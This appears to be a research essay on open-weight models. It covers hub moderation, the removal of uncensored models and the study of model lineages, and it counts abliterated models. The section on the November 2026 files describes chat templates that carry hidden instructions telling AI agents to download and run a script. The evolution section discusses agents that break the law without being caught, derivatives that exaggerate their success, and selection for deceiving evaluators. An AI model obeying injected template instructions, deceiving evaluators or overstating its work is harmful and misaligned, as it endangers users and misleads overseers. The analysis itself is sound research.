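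Hugging Face has far more power over its "Spaces", small applications that run on its servers and let visitors try a model in a browser. Visitors never receive the weights, so when the company shuts a Space down, they lose access at once, just as they would with an API. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each, and used a language model to look for safeguards in the code of those that produce images or video. Of these, only 3 per cent checked what they produced, and none checked what users asked for. The automated reading may have missed some safeguards, and the audit covered only code written by the Spaces' creators. But only a large error would change the overall finding, and Hugging Face could require checks in Spaces without recalling any files.

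### The booby-trapped files of November 2026

Hubs respond faster to malicious software. In May 2026, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, by the security firm HiddenLayer, described a fake OpenAI privacy filter that had reached the top of the trending list. Hugging Face had removed the filter by the time HiddenLayer published.

A subtler case followed in November, when the scan of Hugging Face's public model repositories found five with malicious files. All five were presented as uncensored models. Two had a Windows trojan appended to the weights and a chat template that made the model begin each reply with a command. Running that command launched the trojan, which could steal passwords and watch the user through the webcam. The chat templates in the other three contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

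By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, which had a combined 2,428 downloads two days earlier. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that one of the files was still available that day from Ollama's registry, where its page showed 173 downloads. The file's hash matched that of the malicious one. Someone who had heard only that Hugging Face had dealt with the problem could still install the file with a single command. If the two hubs had exchanged hashes, Ollama could have blocked this copy automatically.

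People who had already downloaded the files still had them. Unlike the holders of a deepfake adapter, they would want to delete their copies, because they were the intended victims, but a recall depends on each of them hearing the news. Vetting models in advance is also hard. The uploader published the first two files with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and swapped in the dangerous ones on the 26th. KIberblick adds that Hugging Face's virus scanner, according to the company's documentation, covers only files under 2 gigabytes. At 4 gigabytes, the compressed Alder-Contracts would be too large for it.

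### Does removal reduce use?

None of these removals eliminated every copy, but they may still have greatly reduced the number of people who used the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that when a platform removes a model, some people can't easily find another copy, and that this is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. Alan Woodward, a security expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, concedes that a determined criminal can strip out a model's safeguards without help, but he says this is very different from giving everyone a model that is already uncensored.

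Removing a published model could plausibly reduce misuse, because some people give up at each extra step. A teenager who wants to make a fake picture of a classmate might try the first search result and stop if it's gone. A ransomware gang would spend a few hours looking for another copy. Where most harm comes from many casual users, as with deepfakes, removal could prevent a lot of it. It would do much less to prevent harms that need only one capable group, such as a serious cyberattack.

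No published study appears to measure a model's use before and after its removal. The hubs could make this comparison without much difficulty, because Civitai had download counts for the models it deleted and Hugging Face has them for the copies. If the 5,000 rescued models had been getting 100,000 downloads a week on Civitai and got 10,000 a week afterwards, the ban would have cut new downloads of those models by 90 per cent, or by less if some people found them elsewhere. Repeating the count some months later would show whether users had just needed time to find the copies. Without such figures, the claim that removal deters casual users rests on common sense and on experience with other kinds of content.

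There is better evidence that falling demand limits the spread of old models. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) measures this in two ways. A model's *time to peak* is its age when its usage is highest. Its *lifespan* is how long its usage stays at or above half of that peak. Suppose Alder passes 50,000 users in its second month, peaks at 100,000 in its fourth, and falls below 50,000 in its tenth. Its time to peak is four months and its lifespan is eight. Because each model is measured against its own peak, niche models can be compared directly with famous ones. But people may keep using a model after its lifespan ends, and Alder might still have 20,000 users two years later.

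Downloads show a similar pattern. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that growth in a model's cumulative downloads slows after several weeks, as initial interest fades and competitors appear. The fit was loose because models followed quite different curves, and for the newest DeepSeek models the curve was partly a forecast. Lambert and Brand's figures on derivatives are consistent with this pattern, since Mistral's models lost their early lead without anyone deleting them.

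Some old models stay in use much longer. Software still downloads the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, because it works well enough. People with many adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 also have a good reason to keep using it, because each adapter works only with the base model it was made for or a closely related one.

Replacing a model with a better one also does little to remove a trait that users want. People abandoned the leaked LLaMA because Meta and others published better models, which could not be recalled either. The abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 will presumably lose most of their users when someone uploads a more capable model with its safeguards removed.

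## Do copied and modified models evolve by selection?

Published models meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection, but this doesn't establish how much selection has shaped them. A trait can also become common because many people deliberately add it when modifying models, and the largest study of published models' family trees mostly records changes of this kind.

Hendrycks argues that selection will favour AI systems with selfish traits. He expects AI systems to meet the three conditions for evolution by selection. Developers will build many systems with different goals and abilities, because an army, a bank and a private person want different things. New systems will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread further than others. He also argues that competition between companies and between countries will lead people to adopt whatever works best and supervise it less and less, so that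 which designs survive will depend more on market success than on anyone's intentions. Finally, he argues that selection tends to produce selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without any intent.

Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when that would help, so it tends to perform better and other companies copy it. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build agents that put people first, less scrupulous agents will outcompete them.

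Derivatives of open-weight models easily satisfy his premises about variation and resemblance. Alder-Contracts, for instance, started with all eight billion of Alder's weights. Some models are also copied far more than others, as the download figures show. The premise about competition fits less well. The companies that publish base models do compete, but a hobbyist whose fine-tune attracts no users can keep publishing, and the Lisbon law firm wants good contracts whether or not anyone else downloads its model. Boudry and Friederich dispute this premise for AI in general, arguing that people still do the selecting.

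The claim about selfishness requires that a model's behaviour affect how widely people copy it. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry denies that this holds for today's language models, arguing that whether a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future propagation. That is plausible for a single running copy but too strong for a published version. If a fine-tune of Alder exaggerates how well it has done each task, the exaggeration may help it spread by leading satisfied users to recommend it and build on it.

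*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each lineage receives. If a system gets more resources by deceiving human evaluators than it would through ability alone, the modelled population evolves towards both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement. People still design most derivatives of open-weight models, so his theorems don't apply directly, but the same risk of rewarding deception arises wherever people choose a model by the impression it makes. It is not known whether deceptive derivatives have spread further than honest ones.

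### Family resemblance among 1.86 million models

Laufer and colleagues looked for signs of evolution in Hugging Face's record of each model. A record contains the model's licence, languages, task, date, download count and tags. One kind of tag identifies the model's parent and whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge. They followed these tags from model to model to assemble family trees.

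In the Granite 3.1 family, all 128 models beyond the first generation of derivatives descend from two fine-tunes of IBM's base model. Copying was clearly unequal, but the family tree doesn't show why. The two fine-tunes may have been the most useful, the earliest, or from the best-known accounts. Testing Lewontin's stricter condition, that prolific parents tend to have prolific offspring, would take many such trees.

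To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues kept only the fine-tunes, because other derivatives rarely have offspring and merges have several parents. They treated each record's text as a counterpart of DNA. For their main measure, they counted how often each term occurs in a record, gave rare terms more weight, and represented the results as a vector, a list of numbers that defines a direction. The similarity of two records is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none.

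Suppose Alder's record has five terms: its own restrictive licence, English, French, Portuguese and text generation. Two people fine-tune Alder, one for medical notes and one for computer code. Each fine-tune's record has four terms: the permissive Apache licence, English, text generation and its speciality. If every term has equal weight, each fine-tune shares two terms with Alder, so their similarity is 2/√(5 × 4), or about 0.45. The two fine-tunes share three terms with each other, so their similarity is 3/√(4 × 4), or 0.75.

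The real data showed the same pattern. Relatives were much more alike than models paired at random, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Laufer and colleagues got similar results when they used two other measures of similarity and when they compared model cards (the pages that describe a model to its users) instead of the records.

If fine-tuning changed traits at random, models would resemble their parents more than their siblings. A fine-tune that changed a random fifth of its parent's traits would keep 80 per cent of them, but two such siblings would share only about 64 per cent, plus any changes that happened to match, because each would have changed independently. For siblings to be more alike than parent and child, people must often be making the same changes to the same model independently. Those changes must also be large, since small ones would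 leave every child close to its parent.

This result mainly describes the most popular base models. Laufer and colleagues sampled sibling pairs in proportion to the number in each family, which grows roughly with the square of the number of children. Granite's five fine-tuned children make 10 pairs, while a model with 500 children makes 124,750. People who fine-tune a less popular model may have less in common.

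### Changes by design and by default

Laufer and colleagues then traced traits from parent to child. Licences changed in about 15 per cent of the 320,065 cases they examined, usually from a restrictive licence to a more permissive one. For example, derivatives of models under Google's Gemma licence often carried Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which allow almost any use. A single ordering of the twenty most common licences fitted 84 per cent of the changes, much more than any ordering would fit if the changes were random. Some of the changes may break the original terms, because the Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the agreement too.

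Restrictive licence terms also disappear when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues found in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) that this happened in 35.5 per cent of transitions from a model to an application. Laufer and colleagues think that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Some developers may instead have chosen a familiar licence without reading the original one.

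Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parents, often only English. The number of Chinese base models has grown, but derivatives have not shifted towards Chinese to a comparable extent. The documentation on a parent's model card is about twice as long as that on its child's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

These consistent directions suggest that most of the changes are deliberate. Someone who fine-tunes Alder for English medical notes picks English examples and describes the result accordingly. In biology, mutations arise without regard to whether they help, and selection acts on them afterwards. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* lists improvement by design as one reason AI could evolve faster than organisms. On Hugging Face, design makes change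 fast, but it means that selection explains less of the change. Selection also needs many generations to build up a complex trait step by step, and most families on Hugging Face are wide but only a few generations deep. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune but only 10,965 chains of four generations, although the longest lines run to nearly 40.

People who make derivatives do not choose every consistent change in them. Developers of fine-tuning software set it to write a model card automatically, and thousands of users left the setting alone. Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways nobody intended, as when the Lisbon engineer weakened Alder's refusals by training it on contracts. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even controlled breeding of AI can go wrong, because breeders can evaluate only outward behaviour and their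 tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry largely accepts this but replies that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia without knowing any genetics.

The main weakness of Laufer and colleagues' study is that they measured descriptions of models, not the weights or what the models do. A developer can change the licence on a record without changing the weights. A model listed as English-only may still answer in French, and an uncensored derivative can keep its parent's description word for word. The records may also make siblings look more alike than they are, because all siblings have a tag naming the same parent and many use the same documentation template. The results are good evidence about how people label and document derivatives, but they don't establish that siblings behave more like each other than like their parent.

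Comparing behaviour directly would answer part of this objection. *LLM DNA* (2025) describes a family tree based on how models respond, without using their release dates. The tree largely matched the order in which model families had appeared, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, and it suggested that Qwen and Gemma had changed faster than Llama. This is evidence that models' behaviour retains traces of their ancestry, but it applies more to successive families from large developers than to the thousands of fine-tunes made by other people.

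Other methods can find relationships that nobody declared. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), PhyloLM estimates a tree from the similarity of models' outputs, and MoTHer estimates one from their weights. MoTHer connects models whose weights are close together and infers which is the parent from the shape of each model's weight distribution. Researchers could test the models in such a tree to check whether the sibling result holds for their behaviour.

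### Merging and recombination

In sexual reproduction, offspring combine genes from two parents, a process called recombination. Merging is the nearest equivalent for models. Suppose two people have fine-tuned Alder separately, producing models A and B. Subtracting Alder's weights from each leaves the changes that each round of training made. A simple merge adds a mixture of these changes back to Alder:

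merged weight = Alder's weight + (1 − *r*) × A's change + *r* × B's change

If a weight is 0.10 in Alder, 0.14 in A and 0.08 in B, the changes from Alder are +0.04 and −0.02. With *r* at 0.25, the merged weight is 0.10 + 0.03 − 0.005 = 0.125. Repeating this for all eight billion weights produces a new model without further training.

Choosing *r* is difficult, and it can differ from one part of the network to another. In *Darwin Family*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidates and uses the better ones to guide its search. Each candidate was a "genome" of fourteen numbers that controlled the mixture. The program screened candidates, built merged models from some of them and tested the models' reasoning. It also used a separate measurement of which parts of each parent mattered most for reasoning.

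The best-known result, Darwin-27B-Opus, scored 86.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question test of graduate-level science, compared with 85.5 and 86.2 per cent for its parents. Its lead over the better parent amounts to one or two questions. The gain was larger on ARC-Challenge, a set of reasoning questions, where the merged model scored 77.9 per cent and the better parent 74. On the general knowledge test MMLU, it scored slightly below that parent. Kim and colleagues also merged models that were themselves merges, so the process can run for more than one generation. Variation, inheritance and selection were all present, but humans chose the parents and the tests that determined which candidates succeeded.

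Recombination also makes it harder to say what selection acts on. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel argues that the units being copied are particular traits and patterns of weights rather than whole models, much as genes outlast the organisms that carry them. After a merge, part of what Alder-Contracts learned could survive in a model with another name, even if everyone deleted Alder-Contracts itself. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes work by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, who suggest that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, though they acknowledge that this is speculative. For published models, individual traits are the more useful unit, because researchers can count them across families. Merges were much rarer than other derivatives in Laufer and colleagues' data, so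 most traits are still copied with the rest of the parent's weights.

### Why a trait becomes more common

A trait may spread because it has become easier to produce, because more people want it, or because a popular base model happens to have it. Who can influence its spread depends on the cause. If a new tool makes the trait easy to add, the toolmaker has the most influence. If users want the trait, removing one model will do little, since they will look for another that has it. If the trait comes from a popular base model, its developer could change thousands of future derivatives by changing the next release.

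The Price equation, which Harris derives for his theory, separates some of these effects. It splits the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next into two terms:

Δz̄ = Cov(*f*/f̄, *z*) + Σ *p*(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *z* is a parent's value for the trait, *f* is its number of offspring and f̄ is the average number of offspring. The covariance, or selection term, is positive if parents with more of the trait have more offspring. The other term, which Harris calls the mutation term, measures changes between parent and child. In it, *z*′ is the average value among a parent's offspring and *p* is the share of the new generation that descends from that parent.

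In a hypothetical population of 100 models, half have permissive licences. Each permissive model has three derivatives and each restrictive model has two, and people relabel 15 per cent of the restrictive models' derivatives as permissive. The next generation has 250 models. Without relabelling, 150 of them, or 60 per cent, would be permissive. Relabelling adds 15 more and brings the share to 66 per cent. Selection therefore accounts for 10 points of the 16-percentage-point rise, and relabelling for the other 6.

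Laufer and colleagues measured how often a child model's licence differs from its parent's, but not whether models with permissive licences have more derivatives. They interpret the drift in licences as a response to "environmental pressures", which may be right, but a trait can drift in this way even if it doesn't affect how often people copy a model.

The selection term doesn't distinguish between a trait that spreads because people want it and one that spreads because it is inherited alongside something else. Suppose Alder has an Apache licence and people make a thousand derivatives of it because it is good at mathematics. Those derivatives would all carry the Apache licence, even if none of the people who made them cared about it. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. It could be common among published models, since *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight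 Foundation Models* (2026) found permissive licences on 61.4 per cent of the 500 top models it examined. The next table lists evidence that would help distinguish the two causes.

| Cause | How the trait spreads | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Easier production | A tool makes the trait cheap to add, so more people add it | Uploads with the trait jump after the tool appears, but downloads per version don't rise |
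| Greater demand | People prefer versions that have the trait | Among similar fine-tunes of one parent, those with the trait get more downloads and derivatives |
| Inheritance from a popular base model | Derivatives keep a trait that their parent already had | The trait rises and falls with one model family, and siblings without it do just as well |

Researchers could already compare sibling models using the data that Laufer and colleagues published, which include parents, dates and download counts. They would need to match models by size, age and how well known their publishers are. Even then, a model that reached the trending list by luck could seem to have traits that users prefer. A hub could address this by showing each visitor equivalent models in random order and recording which ones they choose. To study traits such as honesty or willingness to refuse, researchers would also have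 to run the models, since the data don't cover these traits.

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a reproducible way to decide when an AI system has become evolvable enough to warrant controls. Counting the models that meet the three conditions wouldn't provide one, because nearly every popular family would qualify. Repeated measurements over several years would be more informative, especially when people switch base models, as they did from Mistral's to Qwen's. A trait that was common among Mistral's derivatives and faded along with them was probably hitchhiking, whereas a trait that people kept adding to Llama and then to Qwen must have had some other cause.

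## Do users favour versions with the safety training removed?

Once a model's weights are public, other people can cheaply remove its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, producing an uncensored model. Researchers have counted uncensored models more carefully than derivatives with any other trait, so these models are the best available test of whether people who copy models select for particular behaviour.

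As people moved to new base models, they removed the refusals from those too, so the popularity of a single base model doesn't fully explain the spread of uncensored models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) compared uncensored models from before and after March 2025. The share made from Qwen models rose from 16.6 to 32.1 per cent, and the share made from Google's Gemma models rose from 4.2 to 11.9 per cent. The fullest study, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found that Chinese base models accounted for 1 per cent of new uncensored uploads in early 2024, 55 per cent in the spring of 2025 and about half since then. The remaining explanations are that removing refusals has become easier or that many people want the result.

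### How many uncensored models there are

10a Labs, an AI security company, searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 17,727 repositories. The company's researchers used a language model, GPT-5, to classify them, and it rejected 30 per cent as irrelevant. The rest were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies of such models, 547 merges and 178 malicious datasets. Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The figures may also count the same weights more than once, because two repositories can hold identical copies.

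Sokhansanj had found 8,608 repositories in September 2025, also by keyword. One of the keywords was "roleplay", which picks up models trained to play characters even if their refusals haven't been removed. Sokhansanj also tested whether the models behaved as labelled by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 of them and to five unmodified models. The modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. (10a Labs quotes 74.1 per cent, from an earlier version of the paper.) GPT-5 classified the answers, and its classification of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's on 299 of 300 sampled answers. Larger models were no more compliant than smaller ones. About 3 per cent of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, compared with none of the unmodified models' answers.

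A keyword search misses uncensored models that aren't described that way. To find these, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, drew a network of 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, with links showing which had been made from which. They labelled some by hand and trained a program to infer the rest from their neighbours in the network. For example, a model trained on a dataset with every refusal deleted is probably uncensored. The program identified 11,598 uncensored models. The 84 that the researchers tested answered 69 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 23 per cent for models with safeguards.

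Lin and colleagues use a broader definition than the other studies. They count any model without proper safeguards, including base models that never had any. The most popular model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is one of these base models. The top ten account for nearly half of all the downloads they recorded, and seven of the ten are original releases by their developers, so downloads of those seven aren't evidence that people want refusals removed.

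Two other counts cover only abliterated models. According to NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, there were none in 2023 and more than 5,000 in September 2026. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 story from the American broadcaster NPR published by Michigan Public, put the number on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. The two counts probably used different methods, since the number is unlikely to have fallen by a thousand between May and September.

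| Count by | Date | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Language models without proper safeguards, including base models that never had them |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories matching keywords, including some role-play models |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | Originals, repackaged copies and merges published since January 2024 |
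| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face |
| NCITE | September 2026 | Over 5,000 | Abliterated models |

All of these numbers are small compared with the whole hub. Hugging Face had more than 2 million models when Sokhansanj counted, so uncensored ones made up about 0.4 per cent. Their share of chat models was higher, though, at roughly 2.5 per cent if one repository in six held a chat model, as the scan of November 2026 suggests. 10a Labs found between 879 and 1,077 uncensored uploads a month in early 2026, when the hub was growing by about 80,000 models a month, so they made up a little over 1 per cent of new models.

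Uncensored use also looks rare on machines open to the internet. SentinelLABS and Censys found standing instructions that switch off safeguards on at least 201 of the 175,108 hosts they scanned, or about one in 870. But this count can miss hosts running uncensored models, which don't need such instructions.

### A thousand makers and a few repackagers

At least 1,055 accounts had made an original uncensored model by March 2026, and 61 per cent of them had made only one. The 22 most productive accounts made 31 per cent of the originals. Repackaging is far more concentrated. 10a Labs identified at least 1,011 accounts that repackage uncensored models, but three of them made 52 per cent of the 8,164 copies. Only 24 per cent of the accounts that made originals also repackage models.

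Economists measure this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of everyone's shares. It is 1 if a single account makes every copy and close to 0 if thousands of accounts make equal numbers. The five largest repackagers in 10a Labs' table made 2,905, 936, 364, 218 and 127 copies. Dividing each number by 8,164 gives the shares, and squaring them gives

0.356² + 0.115² + 0.045² + 0.027² + 0.016² ≈ 0.14

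The remaining accounts can only add to this sum, so the index is at least 0.14. If none of them made more than 127 copies, it is at most 0.15. Seven accounts of equal size would also give 0.14. The third-largest repackager describes itself as part of the largest one's team, and counting the two as one account raises the lower bound to 0.17.

The index measures who publishes copies, but downloads are similarly concentrated. Sokhansanj found that five accounts received 60.6 per cent of all downloads of uncensored models and twenty accounts received 85.8 per cent.

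The share of downloads that goes to repackaged copies is harder to determine. Sokhansanj attributes 10.1 per cent of downloads to quantized versions, although these make up almost half the repositories. Across the whole hub, *Economies of Open Intelligence* put the share going to quantized derivatives at about 4 per cent. The 10.1 per cent figure is probably too low, because Sokhansanj also attributes 21.5 per cent of uncensored downloads to a single account, which tops 10a Labs' list of repackagers. Many of that account's quantized models probably lacked the tags that would have identified them as quantized.

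Some repackagers pick out uncensored models, while others convert whatever is published. The second-largest repackager chose models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. The third-largest has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so its 364 uncensored ones are about 1.4 per cent of its output. (10a Labs gives 6 per cent, which doesn't fit its own totals.) A compressed copy of an uncensored model can therefore exist even if nobody wanted that model in particular.

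On average, each original has 2.4 repackaged copies. One maker's 192 originals raise this average because they have about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Other makers' originals average just under two. To tell whether removing refusals makes a model more likely to be repackaged, we would need the same ratio for ordinary fine-tunes of similar age and size, which 10a Labs doesn't report.

### Easier production or greater demand?

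In November 2025 a programmer released a tool that automatically removes a model's refusals. People had published about 89 original uncensored models a month over the previous 22 months, and this rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half. People used the tool to make more than half of the new originals in its first month and again in early 2026. The number of makers rose from about 640 to 1,055. People who used the tool were more likely to make a second model than people who fine-tuned.

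Easier production explains much of this jump, but perhaps not all of it. If 54 per cent of the 338 came from the tool, people were still making about 155 a month in other ways, well above the earlier average of 89. But that average covers almost two years, and monthly output may already have been close to 155 by the end of that period.

How people use the models is better evidence of demand. 10a Labs searched GitHub for applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model, and narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643. Programmers were creating about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool appeared. At about that time Sokhansanj noticed that growth in the number of uncensored models was slowing, so the release of new models can't be the only reason programmers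 were creating more applications.

10a Labs thinks the programmers were responding to easier distribution. The growth came as Ollama's registry matured and made it simple to build a model into an application. Of the 1,643 applications, 43 per cent mention Ollama in their documentation, while 14 per cent refer to direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powers 30 per cent of the applications, mainly because it was readily available in the registry. These programmers seem to have valued convenience more than having thousands of versions to choose from.

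Convenience alone wouldn't lead a programmer to pick an uncensored model over an ordinary one that is just as easy to install, so there must be some demand for uncensored models. It is unclear whether that demand has grown faster than interest in open-weight models generally. The monthly number of new applications built on uncensored models rose about five- or sixfold in a year and a half, while Lambert and Brand found that total downloads of prominent open-weight models rose sixfold in a single year. These are different kinds of measure, but they suggest that uncensored applications may have grown only because everything built on open-weight models was growing. 10a Labs didn't count new applications built on ordinary models over the same months, which would have settled this. Its count of uncensored applications also has gaps, because GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, a limit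 that particularly affected the Chinese and Japanese searches.

Request queues show demand directly. The largest repackager has a public page where users ask it to convert particular models, and the page has about 3,000 discussions so far. 10a Labs doesn't say how many of the requests were for uncensored models, but it estimates that 80 per cent of the account's output was uncensored. If the same share applied to requests, about 2,400 would be for uncensored models. A researcher could find the actual number by reading the requests.

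### Measuring the trait's relative growth

The number of uncensored models could multiply while their share of the hub stayed the same, because the rest of the hub is growing too. Population geneticists compare two such growth rates by using log-odds. If *p* is the share of models that have a trait, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), which is the number of models with the trait divided by the number without it. The trait's relative growth rate, *s*, is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds divided by the time elapsed, *t*:

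*s* = [ln(*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)) − ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁))] / *t*

In the earlier example, one version of Alder doubles every month and the other every two months. The odds in favour of the first version double every two months, so *s* is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 a month. If both versions doubled every month, *s* would be zero.

Michigan Public's counts of abliterated models can be roughly compared with the total number of models on the hub. The story gives a count of 6,000 for May 2026, when the hub had about 2.75 million models, judging by the figures for January and November. The comparison for 2024 is less certain because the story gives only the year for its count of 600. Lin and colleagues cite a total of 700,000 models on the hub in June 2024, and assuming steady growth from there to Sokhansanj's 2 million gives about 1.25 million in December.

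| If the count of 600 dates from | Share then | Share in May 2026 | Months | *s* per month | Odds double every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 0.086% | 0.22% | 23 | 0.04 | 17 months |
| December 2024 | 0.048% | 0.22% | 17 | 0.09 | 8 months |

The number of abliterated models has therefore been growing relative to the rest of the hub by between 4 and 9 per cent a month. This probably overstates the growth of uncensored models as a whole, because abliteration was a new technique in 2024 and some of the people using it would otherwise have removed refusals by fine-tuning. NCITE found that abliterated models now outnumber those uncensored by other methods. The broader counts suggest a much slower rise, from 0.43 per cent of the hub in Sokhansanj's data to about 0.47 per cent in 10a Labs' data six months later, although the two counts used different keywords and rules.

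A share of repositories measures what people upload. *p* would show what users select only if it were the share of downloads, measured in the same way on two dates. Sokhansanj provides one download count, 43.1 million for all the uncensored models together, and has published the data-collection program, so someone could repeat the count.

### What people want them for

Many uncensored models are described as being for adult role-play or storytelling. Lin and colleagues searched the models' descriptions for words that indicate their purpose. They found 3,446 models for adult role-play, in which the model plays a character in conversation with the user, and 2,369 for adult storytelling. Fewer were for coding without restrictions (807), offensive cybersecurity (413), and medical advice or anatomy (390). The largest category, with 5,056 models, was general uncensored content. Many models appear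 in more than one category.

Of 52 websites that Lin and colleagues found running on uncensored models, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found only 32 that involved uncensored models, though criminals may use the models without discussing them there.

The two studies of GitHub differ on how many applications are harmful. 10a Labs classed 411 of its 1,643 applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on the absence of safeguards. It called the other 75 per cent ambiguous. Lin and colleagues, whose reviewers read the applications by hand, found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged most benign and classed only 14 as malicious, all of them for adult role-play or stories.

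Part of the gap arises because 10a Labs searched for suspicious kinds of application as well as for the names of models. Part comes from judgement about which tools are malicious, since a tool that probes a network for weaknesses looks much the same whether a criminal or a security consultant uses it. Of 10a Labs' applications, 16 per cent were cybersecurity tools, and nine were dedicated malware generators. Few of the 1,643 applications can have had a large audience, as they averaged about seven stars (a star is GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark).

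Some people want an uncensored model because ordinary ones refuse reasonable requests. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) says that safety training makes models refuse many legitimate questions from soldiers, particularly about violence, terrorism and military technology. Security researchers have the same difficulty, because a request to examine malware resembles a request to write it. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards are useful for security research and for catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks.

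A model that refused only harmful requests would satisfy users who want fewer mistaken refusals. It wouldn't satisfy those who want pornography from a model trained not to write it, or those who object on principle. The developer of the automated tool told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate.

A few users openly want help with violence or crime. NPR reported that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives, and that someone on a cybercrime forum wanted a model for making scam calls. These are anecdotes, and better evidence is hard to get because people run the models privately. In September 2026, NCITE showed members of Congress that such a model would plan an attack and then encourage the user to go ahead, but the demonstration didn't measure how often people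 make such requests.

### Companies that sell access

Some companies charge for uncensored models, which is good evidence that customers value the trait. One business described by 10a Labs sells access to 144 models, most of them conventional. It commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known maker of free ones, and reportedly cut the refusal rate to 2.2 per cent. It charges $0.20 per million tokens (fragments of text) for its general uncensored model and $0.50 for one intended for role-play. The commissioned model is also free to download, and hobbyists have published 73 repackaged copies of it.

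Of the 52 websites that Lin and colleagues studied, 37 per cent sold subscriptions and 35 per cent sold credits that customers spend on each request. The rest were free. One adult role-play site had more than 14,000 active users and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid, and they treat that number as a minimum.

That site's more expensive subscriptions gave access to more powerful models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights are private and whose safeguards the site could not remove. About 71 per cent of the 52 websites likewise offered models with safeguards, or with private weights, alongside uncensored ones. Even customers who came for uncensored conversation were apparently willing to accept some refusals to get a more capable model.

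### Is safety training a handicap?

Safety training puts a model at a disadvantage when it makes the model refuse what a user wants. Refusals are common in adult fiction, fairly common in security work, occasional in military or medical work, and rare in most other uses. The Lisbon law firm would gain nothing from an uncensored Alder, because the original would not refuse to draft any of its contracts, and the uncensored version might make slightly more errors.

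The overall figures are consistent with a handicap limited to such niches. All the uncensored models that Sokhansanj tracked had 43.1 million downloads in total, while a single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million. Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on the request-routing service OpenRouter. Customers of that service can switch models easily, so if refusals annoyed most of them, hosting companies would have a good reason to offer more uncensored models.

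These comparisons may understate demand. Automated systems probably inflate the downloads of ordinary models more than those of uncensored ones, because fewer businesses use the uncensored ones. Hugging Face's figures also leave out Ollama's registry, where many of the applications get their models, and Lin and colleagues found copies of a third of the uncensored models they studied on other hubs. Hosting companies may also avoid uncensored models because they fear bad publicity, even if their customers want them.

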